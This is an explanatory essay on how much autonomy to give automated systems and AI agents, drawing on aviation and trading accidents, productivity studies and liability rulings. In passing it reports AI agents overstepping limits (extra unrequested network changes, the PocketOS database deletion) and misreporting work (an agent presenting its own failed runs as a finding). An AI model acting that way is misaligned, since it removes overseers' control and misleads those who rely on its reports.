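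The controller was poorly placed to have the final say that night. He was alone, covering two radar screens about ten feet apart, and maintenance had disabled the visual collision alert and the main telephone system. A colleague in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried three times to call him. The controller also had no display of the instructions TCAS had given the pilots. The only report of them he could have heard came 13 seconds before the collision, and by then he had turned to the other screen.

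Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, concluded that the aircraft at Überlingen would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. It recommended that TCAS instructions rank above the controller's. MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, on an aviation website, reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules accordingly in November 2003.

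The collision shows that a human override can make automation less safe. When two machines coordinate, a person who overrides one can cancel the protection that both provide. A company whose agents work together faces a milder version of this problem. If one agent cancels an order because another has found a better supplier, and a manager then blocks the replacement, no seals arrive. Someone has to decide beforehand whose instruction takes priority, and everyone has to learn the same rule.

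The ranking also needs an end point. TCAS keeps recalculating and can strengthen or reverse its instruction if the other aircraft does something unexpected. Once the danger passes, TCAS no longer takes priority, and the controller is again responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

### The crash of May 2010

By 2010, automated systems executed nearly all US share orders, and the fastest exchanges responded in under a thousandth of a second. A trader could choose what to sell and under what conditions, but a program chose when to sell and how much to sell at a time.

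On 6 May 2010, a large trader gave a program an order to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the S&P 500 share index, representing about $4.1 billion. Gary Gensler, head of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the futures regulator, gave the US Senate the official account in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler* (Gensler, 2010). The program aimed to make up 9% of trading volume. The trader had set no minimum price or minimum time for the sale, so the program would keep selling even if the market fell rapidly.

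A volume target can make a program sell faster during a panic, even though it looks cautious because it stops one seller from swamping the market. For example, if the target is 9% of volume and 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program would sell 900. If frightened traders then doubled the volume, it would sell 1,800 at whatever price they offered, because the person who set the rule beforehand left out the most important condition, a price limit.

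Other programs bought the cheap contracts and sold the related shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. In *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure*, Schapiro (2010), who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said that broad share indexes dropped more than 5% in five minutes and recovered almost as quickly. More than 300 securities fell by over 60%, and some trades were made at a penny a share or less. Schapiro stressed that several factors had combined. The big order was only part of the cause, as markets were already fragile because of the European debt crisis.

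The fallback was a five-second pause in trading. The futures exchange's software halts trading when it detects that a chain of automatic sell orders could push the price too far. The CFTC explained that a halt gives new orders time to arrive and restore balance. E-Mini prices began to rise after the pause, which suggests that it helped, though one episode can't establish what would have happened without it.

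The five-second pause was too short for any official to investigate. If it worked, it did so by interrupting a chain reaction long enough for other buyers, many of them programs, to return. People took back control later and more slowly. Exchanges cancelled about 20,000 trades under market rules for undoing them, a remedy that a pilot doesn't have. Within weeks, exchanges also began to halt trading in individual shares whose price moved 10% in five minutes. In November, the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to check orders automatically before sending them to the market.

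### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, was subject to that rule when its software went wrong on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a technician who had copied new code to only seven of the company's eight order-routing servers. The eighth still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused that program's on-switch, so the first suitable orders to reach the eighth server started the old program.

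That program split large orders into small ones. It originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when the order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the program, which then no longer stopped. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight lost over $460 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the losses nearly bankrupted the company.

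Senior staff noticed large positions building up in one account when the market opened. But the monitoring screen could not block orders, gave no automatic alerts and did not show the account's limits, so anyone watching had to know them already. It also lagged when trading was heavy. Earlier that morning, starting almost an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that named the old program. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not act on them.

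The staff then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old program on those as well. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. With a rule to disconnect first and diagnose afterwards, the staff could have limited the damage before they understood the fault.

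Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. In 45 minutes, the company built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares bought and shares sold, or roughly $2.5 million a second. At that pace, an automatic block would have acted almost at once. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in another part of the business.

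Knight's managers formally had authority over the trading throughout, but in practice they could only watch it on a screen. A human on the loop needs a way to stop the system faster than harm accumulates, and at 1,500 trades a second only another program can do that.

### Repairing a network overnight

Computer networks seem well suited to agents built on language models, since faults happen at night and the evidence is scattered across logs and settings. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* (2026), Markus Nispel, an executive at the network company Extreme Networks, describes how this could work. In his example, an agent detects a problem at 2 a.m., traces it to a wrongly configured policy, confirms that its fix stays within set boundaries, and applies it. In the morning, a person reads a summary with links to the logs and the reasons for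 each change.

In a second version, a home-made agent fixes the same fault but also makes three other changes, all broader than anyone intended. Its constraints did not require it to flag them. The person who reads the logs sees that the network is stable and doesn't investigate further.

Nispel's scenario is an illustration, and his company sells network equipment, so it is much weaker evidence than an accident report or a controlled test. It describes what a good handover might look like, but not how often one succeeds. Convincing evidence would compare an agent with engineers on how many faults each repaired, how many outages each caused and how often people had to reverse their changes.

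In this example, the engineer used to diagnose the fault and approve the fix, but now sets the agent's boundaries in advance and reviews the results hours later. Nispel calls this being "on the loop", but nobody is watching while the engineer sleeps, so by the usual definition the human is out of the loop until morning. He sensibly recommends that agents only make suggestions at first.

His sketch does not include an automatic fallback, which matters more for a change made at 2 a.m. than a good summary at 9 a.m. The software could save the old settings, apply the new ones provisionally, and restore the old ones after ten minutes unless tests from outside the agent confirm that the network works. Without that confirmation the change would be undone, whereas under a veto window a change goes through unless someone objects. Restoring the settings would not undo other harm the agent had done,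 such as leaking a password or deleting a log.

Security work adds pressure to skip human approval, because an intruder can act while the defender waits for it. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reflects a growing view that companies with thousands of agents can't rely on a person's approval. Cutting one laptop off the network for an hour does little harm if the alarm is false, while shutting down a hospital's records system might do more harm than the intruder. A company could therefore authorise agents in advance to disconnect a laptop, and keep a person on call to approve a shutdown of the records system.

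### Do these lessons apply to language-model agents?

None of the software in the aviation and trading cases was a language model, and the trading programs followed fixed instructions. The cooling software learned from data, but it could only adjust equipment. An agent built on a language model works more slowly and can take a much wider range of actions.

An agent's slowness helps in some ways, because one that takes several seconds to choose each step can't make 1,500 trades a second by calling a tool for each. It is also a poor candidate to replace TCAS, since pilots should begin responding to a TCAS alert within five seconds. It could more plausibly set targets for a faster controller, for example by choosing tomorrow's temperature range while existing software adjusts the pumps.

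But slow agents can still start fast processes. The PocketOS deletion took a single request. An agent could also write a trading program that runs at full speed after the agent has finished. The database or exchange that receives the requests therefore needs its own limits, in addition to any limits on how often the agent acts.

An agent's wide choice of actions is a bigger problem. Engineers could list the permitted range for each of the 12 settings that Luo and colleagues' controller chose, and TCAS issues only a handful of vertical instructions. Nobody can list every permitted action for an agent that can write and run its own code. A company can limit effects that other software can measure, such as money spent, data sent out or machines disconnected, but many kinds of mistakes fall outside these limits.

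An automatic stop also needs a signal that something is wrong. A cooling system has thermometers, and a trading firm can add up its positions. The warehouse could track orders and spending, which would catch an order ten times too large. No sensor would show that the seals were the wrong type, so an automatic stop is of little use against that mistake.

The lessons from trading may apply more directly to interactions between agents. Trumpler and colleagues mention that Pactum AI already supplies agents that negotiate with suppliers for large firms such as Walmart. If a port closes and hundreds of buyers' agents turn to the same fast supplier, each may act sensibly while together they use up its stock and drive up the price. Every agent could stay within its limits, as most of the programs trading in May 2010 may have done. The supplier or the marketplace would have to impose any pause, because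 no single buyer can see all the orders.

Language models could also help people use the authority they have. Knight's 97 emails contained a useful warning in a form that busy people ignored. A model that read such messages could have alerted someone, or paused the system if Knight had given it that power. Permission to pause is much safer than permission to trade, as long as pausing is harmless. Pausing a broker's router usually loses the broker some business, but a needless pause in a hospital system could hurt someone, and an aircraft in flight can't be paused at all.

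The old method should stay ready wherever it still works. For the pump seals, that could be the simple reorder rule. It would keep buying from the slower supplier, but staff would know exactly what it would do while they investigated the agent. They should also practise switching to it, since an untested fallback may fail as Knight's old code did.

A warehouse can also slow down, which the pilots over Überlingen could not do. A seal order can usually wait until morning, and the company has to approve 480 actions an hour only because it chose to run 40 agents at that pace. Ten agents would need one full-time reviewer instead of four. If the company wants all 40, it can let them compare prices overnight but hold orders that are hard to undo until someone has time to read them.

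## Do the claimed efficiency gains hold up?

Companies accept the work of supervising agents because they expect the benefits to outweigh it. These can come from faster work, fewer waits for approval or better decisions. If an agent compares the suppliers, it saves the purchasing manager part of her morning. If it no longer waits for her approval, the seals may arrive a day sooner, though she saves only the few minutes she would have spent on the request. A better choice of supplier might save no time but lower the price, much as Google's cooling software cut energy use.

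### The warehouse agent's accounts

A company can work out whether an agent is worth having by subtracting what people still have to do, and what still goes wrong, from the time the agent saves:

Net gain = time saved − specification − review − correction − expected cost of failures

Specification is the time people spend telling the agent what to do, including setting its limits. Review is the time they spend checking its work, and correction is the time they spend fixing the errors they find. Failures are the errors they miss. The agent's running costs should also be subtracted, but the example leaves them out.

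All the figures here are invented. As before, 1% of the agent's orders are wrong, a wrong order costs $2,000 and a review costs $3. An order used to take the manager 15 minutes, and her time costs $60 an hour. Fixing an error before the order goes out takes her 40 minutes.

| Per 1,000 orders | Reviewer catches 50% | Reviewer catches 10% | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
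| Specification (10 hours) | −$600 | −$600 | −$600 |
| Review | −$3,000 | −$3,000 | $0 |
| Correction | −$200 | −$40 | $0 |
| Failures | −$10,000 | −$18,000 | −$20,000 |
| Net gain | $1,200 | −$6,640 | −$5,600 |

The agent saves 250 hours of ordering in every column, but the company comes out ahead in only one.

This overstates the agent's cost, because the manager also made mistakes when she ordered by hand. If she got 0.6% of orders wrong, those errors cost the company $12,000 per 1,000 orders, which it no longer pays. Adding that saving makes the result positive in all three columns. The cost of failures should therefore be the cost of the agent's failures minus the cost of failures under the old method. A company that never measured its error rate under the old method can't tell whether its agent is making or losing money.

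Better decisions could matter more than anything in the table. If the average order is worth $4,000 and the agent finds prices 1% lower, the company saves $40,000, far more than the manager's time is worth. But more autonomy won't necessarily improve decisions. In the simulated supply chain that Trumpler and colleagues studied, it lowered costs for some firms and raised them for others.

Removing the approval step would also end the waits. Suppose ten of the 1,000 orders are urgent, and a night's delay costs $200 for each. The company would save this $2,000 along with the cost of the reviews. A reviewer who catches half the errors would still be worth keeping.

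Productivity gains and the need for oversight also tend to rise together. In an analysis of 2 million conversations with Claude, covered in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*, the largest productivity gains were on complex work, which also needs the most human oversight. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, told Axios that Claude can produce an overview of research in minutes, but that its value depends on the user's ability to evaluate it. An estimate that counts only the minutes saved will therefore exaggerate the gain most on the tasks where the saving looks largest.

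### Do auto mode users get more done?

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it claimed that among business customers who had adopted the mode, "auto mode users ship about 25% more PRs". A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to shared code that colleagues usually review before accepting.

Anthropic gives no comparison group, period or method for the 25% figure. It may have compared people who used auto mode with people who approved actions by hand, or the same people before and after they switched. Either comparison could produce a gap of that size even if auto mode had no effect.

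If the comparison is between different people, the difference could reflect who uses auto mode, since business users chose it for themselves. Suppose heavy users ship ten pull requests a week and light users ship five, whichever mode they use. If three quarters of auto mode users are heavy users, but only 40% of the others are, the two groups average 8.75 and 7 pull requests. Auto mode users then ship 25% more even though auto mode has no effect. A difference like this between the groups is likely, since experienced users of Claude Code already turned off approvals more often than beginners did.

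Comparing the same people over time would avoid this problem, but new models came out during 2026 and people got better at using them, so their output might have risen anyway. Anthropic could now produce a better estimate, because it switched the default for some plans in August and planned to switch others later. It could compare customers whose default had changed with customers whose default had not, including those who never touched the setting.

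Auto mode reduces waiting. In *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. The agent could not have produced them if it had stopped at 10:05 to ask a question.

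If approvals had been the main constraint on programmers, output would probably have risen by much more than 25%. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different groups of customers, but people still have to decide what to build and review the results. The Nuro engineer switches out of auto mode when Claude reviews other people's code on his behalf, and he checks each review before it goes out.

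### More changes and more value

A new payment system and a corrected typo can each count as one pull request. The count also rises if an agent splits one change into three, or introduces a bug and later fixes it. The efficiency gain depends on whether the extra code is useful and how much work it causes later.

The evidence suggests that coding agents produce better work than many critics expected. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 pull requests from five commercial coding agents and from comparable human programmers, and tracked maintenance for 90 days after projects accepted them. The agents' code had fewer signs of security problems than the human code, and no agent's code needed more maintenance per line. But the products differed widely. Projects reversed changes by OpenAI's Codex half as often as human changes, but reversed those by another agent, Devin, 1.3 times as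 often.

Even if upkeep per line stays the same, a team that produces 25% more code has 25% more maintenance work. *Agentic Much?* (2026) describes an earlier study of projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor. Development sped up in the first two months, while the code became more complex and automatic checks produced more warnings over time.

Some of the extra work also falls on people who never used the agent. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) cites research in which projects eventually accepted more than 80% of Claude Code's pull requests, but warns that agents may strain reviewers. If a team goes from 40 pull requests a week to 50 and each takes half an hour to review, its reviewers need another five hours a week.

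Surveys of users easily miss some of the burden that agents create. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers who use coding agents, asked how many hours their own tools had saved or lost them in the past week. The median answer was nine hours saved, whether or not the engineers complained of useless output. The question did not cover time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material, or mental effort. One engineer wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired", though more engineers said agents had reduced their mental effort (51%) than said agents had increased it (31%).

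### METR's trials with programmers

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) lists several controlled trials that found gains from AI. Such trials assign AI use at random, by person or by task, so keen users can't distort the comparison. Programmers worked 56% faster with AI in one trial and produced 26% more on average in a set of field experiments. But these trials tested tools that suggest text or answer questions, and a person still carried out the work.

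The best-known negative result is now mostly of historical interest. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 programmers complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, usually Cursor. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

The programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time cleaning up its code. The slowdown shows little about today's agents, because the programmers worked with the AI step by step instead of handing over whole tasks. But the gap between their estimate and the measured time is a good reason to distrust self-reported savings,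 such as the engineers' nine hours.

METR, which ran this trial, began a second one in August 2025. It recruited ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In its follow-up, METR (2026) reports the change in the time that tasks took when programmers could use AI:

| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
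| Late 2025, ten of the original programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so these figures alone don't establish that AI saved time. METR considers the figures unreliable and thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

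The reanalysis *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This supports the idea that the missing tasks matter, because the overall estimate would be too low if programmers had withheld many tasks like these.

Agents also make it harder to measure how long a task takes. Several programmers struggled to report this because they worked on something else while an agent ran. If an agent takes an hour but the programmer spends only ten minutes instructing it and checking the result, either figure could be the right one to count, depending on whether the company is short of time or of programmers.

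### A supervised agent at Alibaba

The clearest field experiment with a supervised agent comes from Taobao, the online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. Randomly chosen workers got an agent that handled standard problems under their supervision, while they handled everything else. The control group handled all their chats themselves.

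The average length of chats simple enough for the agent fell by 16.8%. Customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem within a week, but their ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. Only 5.8% of chats were simple enough, so the average length across all chats fell by just 3.2%, and ratings did not change significantly.

The other chats also improved slightly, with length falling by 1.8% and ratings rising by 0.091 points. Workers with an agent switched away from these chats less often, apparently because they had fewer others to handle. Since these chats made up 94% of the total, they probably account for more than half of the overall time saved. The agent may therefore have helped most by freeing workers' attention for other customers, which a test of the agent alone would not measure.

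Human workers took over 65% of the chats that the agent started. Wang and colleagues matched each of the agent's chats with a similar one from the control group:

| What happened | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.858 |
| Software detected a problem beyond the agent's ability, and the worker took over | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
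| The worker decided to take over | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
| Software detected a frustrated customer, and the worker took over | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.928 |

The agent saved a lot of time on a third of its chats but lost some of that time to corrections on the rest. The figures in individual rows are less reliable than the overall results, however. Chats that the agent finished alone were probably easier, and customers who lost patience with the agent might also have been difficult for a person to help. Matching can't fully remove these differences, because nobody knows which customers in the control group would have lost patience with an agent.

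Workers put less effort into the chats they took over from frustrated customers, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers saw little hope of rescuing these chats, since the software usually flagged them late. Pay might also have contributed. Workers could earn a quality bonus on the chats they handled in full, but the paper describes no such bonus for chats suitable for the agent. Earlier takeovers seem to go better, but they require closer monitoring, which raises the cost of review.

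It is also unclear how much money Alibaba saved. The experiment measured how long chats lasted, but workers typically had about three open at once, so shortening a chat by a minute doesn't save a minute of labour. Alibaba also paid workers for each chat suitable for the agent, whether the agent or the worker handled it. The agent dates from 2024, and workers would probably need to take over from a current one less often.

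### Finished work without a supervisor

The Remote Labor Index tests whether an agent can complete a whole freelance project on its own. According to The Decoder, it contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers. The projects cover fields such as architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

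When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, tested by July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. This is remarkable progress in about a year. It concerns finished work that a client might pay for, and it is much harder to explain away than a count of pull requests.

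The index leaves out the cost of finding out which projects succeeded. A client who receives an agent's work doesn't have a professional's version to compare it with, or a trained evaluator to make the comparison. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude. The client would have had to open the model in the right program to notice this.

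Software can't yet take over this check. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. It ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it is useful for tracking progress, but a company that relied on it to approve deliveries would accept a lot of bad work.

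The value of an automation rate depends on how much failed attempts cost. The average project in the index costs $600. Suppose a client always tries an agent first, spends $150 on it, and hires a freelancer for $600 if the result isn't good enough. The $150 is the spending limit that the evaluators set for Fable 5, so a real attempt might cost less. At a success rate of 15.8%, the client avoids an average of $95 in freelance fees per project, which is less than the agent costs. At 41.3%, the client avoids $248 and saves $98 after paying for the agent, but the extra checking could cost that much if it takes an hour of an architect's time.

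This calculation counts a failed attempt as worthless, but people can often repair one. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested agents on the regular tasks of Epoch AI's staff, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, which a busy reader could easily have believed.

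Fable 5.1 made acceptable basic charts on the first try so often that Epoch removed the task from its test and partly automated it in its daily work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six newer models met Epoch's standard for employees on the remaining tasks. This is compatible with a 41.3% success rate on freelance projects, because an agent can do well on two projects in five without being reliable enough at any one kind of work for people to stop checking it.

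### Why the economy barely shows it

If companies are gaining as much as they claim, we might expect a clear rise in output per hour worked across the economy. So far, the evidence for one is weak. The economist Jason Furman thinks that AI has begun to raise US productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), he also estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% together with the stock market boom. These figures measure the effect of extra spending, so they aren't evidence that AI makes workers more productive.

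Researchers at the US central bank reach similar conclusions. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that most of the recent pickup in US productivity growth began before generative AI spread. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but that this explains little of the overall pickup.

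Large gains at some companies can still be real even if they are hard to see in economy-wide figures, because each affects only a small part of the economy. At Alibaba, a 16.8% reduction on suitable chats amounted to 3.2% across all chats. Similarly, suppose for illustration that programming makes up 2% of a country's costs, half of it uses agents, and agents raise output there by 25%. Total output would rise by 0.25%, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation if spread over two years. Carollo and colleagues add that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

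Some of the time saved may also never become extra output. The engineers in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* used agents partly for exploration and for tasks they would otherwise have put off. Such work can be useful, but people usually put off the tasks that matter least, so an hour saved on one may be worth less than an hour of their normal work. If a manager finishes her orders by eleven and spends the rest of the morning reviewing what other people's agents wrote, the company's output may not change.

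Executives also seem to overestimate the gains, as METR's programmers did. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at US firms, who perceived larger productivity gains from AI than were measured. The executives attributed the gains mostly to new products and higher demand, and less to cutting costs. This suggests that time saved may not be the largest benefit, although companies advertise it most.

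The economic data also lag behind the technology. Carollo and colleagues completed most of their analysis in June 2026, when the best published score on the Remote Labor Index was far below November's 41.3%. If slow adoption is the main reason for the small effect, productivity should rise noticeably as more firms use current agents. But if most of the time saved goes to reviewing and correcting the agents' work, companies could keep reporting faster work for years while output per hour hardly changes.

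## Who is responsible, and what must stay with a person?

Even an agent that saves time on most orders will sometimes make an expensive mistake. Suppose the warehouse agent orders 60,000 pump seals instead of 600. At €7 each, they cost €420,000, and the company ships only 50 a day, so they would last more than three years. The supplier has already made them and wants to be paid. The loss could fall on the purchasing manager who uses the agent, her employer, the company that provided the software, or the supplier.

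### Who pays for the seals

Under agency law, a human buyer can commit his employer to any order within his authority, and often to a larger one if the employer has given the supplier reason to think he may place it. Software isn't a person, so it can't be an agent in this legal sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats programs as tools of the people who use them, even when they malfunction in ways nobody expected. But an order that software sends through the company's own login will normally still count as the company's order, much as a human buyer's would.

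Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did.

The company's best argument is that the supplier must have noticed the mistake. Courts in many countries won't enforce a contract if one side knew that the other had made a serious error about its terms. A supplier that has sold the company 600 seals at a time for years has good reason to query an order for 60,000. But the supplier's own software may have accepted the order before any employee saw it.

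In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide whose knowledge counts when programs make the trades. After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, programs traded at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, but the court ruled that it had no right to. Because the programs had no knowledge of their own, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known, and found that he had not known of any mistake. Those programs followed fixed rules, whereas an agent built on a language model works out its actions as it goes, so a court would find it harder to trace its decisions to anything a programmer knew.

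The company could also try to recover the money from the software provider. Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful, but it mainly covers injuries and damage to consumers' property. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates only individuals, so the company can't use it. The company would have to rely on its contract with the provider, and software contracts commonly cap damages at about a year's fees. If the company pays €20,000 a year, it might recover only €20,000 of the €420,000, even if it proves that a software fault added the zeros.

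| Who | Why they might bear the loss | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The employer | The order came through its login | It may have a right to cancel, or proof that the supplier knew of the mistake |
| The manager | She set up the agent or approved the order | Employers usually absorb ordinary mistakes at work, and many countries limit claims against employees |
| The software provider | A defect caused the error | The contract probably caps its liability |
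| The supplier | It knew of the mistake, or misled the agent | The company has to prove this |

The employer will therefore usually bear most of the loss. This seems reasonable, since it chose to use the agent, could have limited the size of the order and can buy insurance. The weak point is the cap on the provider's liability, because if the fault lies in the model, only the provider can fix it, and the cap leaves it with little money at stake.

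A supplier might also object that its website accepts orders only from people. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether a customer may let an agent use her account. In their economic model, letting platforms refuse any agent discourages investment in useful automation, while letting customers use any agent leaves other people with part of the risk. They prefer certification, which would prevent a platform from refusing an agent merely for being automated if it meets requirements such as keeping audit records and letting the customer revoke its access. Their simulations only illustrate the model. Still, a certificate would be a convenient place to agree in advance on who bears losses, and it could require the supplier to confirm any order ten times larger than usual.

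### Air Canada's chatbot and later rulings

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied within the 90 days, but got no refund.

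Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said this treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity "responsible for its own actions", a description people often remember as the airline's own claim. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was simply part of the website, for which the airline was responsible.

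Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which required showing that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that the information was misleading, that the airline had not taken reasonable care over it, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

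The decision supports less than people often claim. The chatbot only gave information, and Moffatt won because the airline had been careless, so the case doesn't establish that a company must honour whatever its software promises or orders. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, and a better-prepared company might have done better. In a message to a legal mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the law scholar Steve Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem only superficially.

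A Chinese court reached the opposite result in January 2026, in a case with very different facts. According to Sixth Tone, a user named Liang asked an AI about a university, and its answer described a campus that doesn't exist. When he objected, it replied that it would compensate him if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for nearly 10,000 yuan. The court held that an AI can't make "legally binding expressions of intent", and that the developer had not authorised it to make any on the company's behalf. The law firm Gowling WLG reports that neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

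Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* adds that the judges treated the AI's answers as a service, not a product, so users must prove both fault and harm. Liang had not shown that the invented campus caused him any loss, whereas Moffatt had paid for two flights.

The Hangzhou reasoning wouldn't help the warehouse much. Nobody had authorised the Chinese chatbot to promise money, but the company gave its agent a login so that it could place orders. Neither ruling deals with the hard case, an order that exceeds what the company allowed.

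There is still little law on AI agents that take actions. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers as passing the cost of chatbots' invented answers on to businesses. But PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), on agents that browse, buy and deal with customers, calls the question "wide open". US regulators at least seem unlikely to accept an agent's independence as an excuse. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. Brinsa applies the point to the PocketOS deletion, where calling the agent "rogue" doesn't explain how it got the power to delete a database.

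### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn could leave nobody responsible for what they do. We normally hold people responsible only for things they could foresee and control. Neither the maker nor the user of a learning machine can fully predict its behaviour, and the machine itself can't be held responsible. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* reports the same worry about agents that generate hypotheses, run experiments and write papers. If an agent fabricates a result and a patient suffers, it may be unclear whom to hold responsible.

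The usual reply is that the law can hold the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent, liable without proof that anyone foresaw the particular mistake. A company that lets software buy parts knows that the software will sometimes buy the wrong ones, much as a company with delivery vans knows that some will crash. This reply works for the 60,000 seals, because a buyer owes the price whether or not anyone was careless.

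It works less well for people who have no contract with the company. Suppose the agent orders the wrong type of seal, a customer's pump fails, and water floods the shop next door. If a human buyer had carelessly picked that seal, his employer would generally have to pay for the damage, even if it had trained and supervised him well. Software can't be careless in the legal sense, so the shopkeeper may have to prove that the company itself was careless. If the company tested its agent and set sensible limits, the shopkeeper might get nothing.

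In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care can't remove the risk of harm to third parties. One solution would be to treat an agent's actions as an employee's, so that the company pays whenever it would have had to pay for an employee's mistake. The Hangzhou court worried that liability without fault would hold back innovation. That concern is stronger for a chatbot that answers millions of questions than for a company that saves money by letting software act on its behalf. In the second case, someone has to bear the cost of the occasional flood, and the company can plan for it better than the shopkeeper can.

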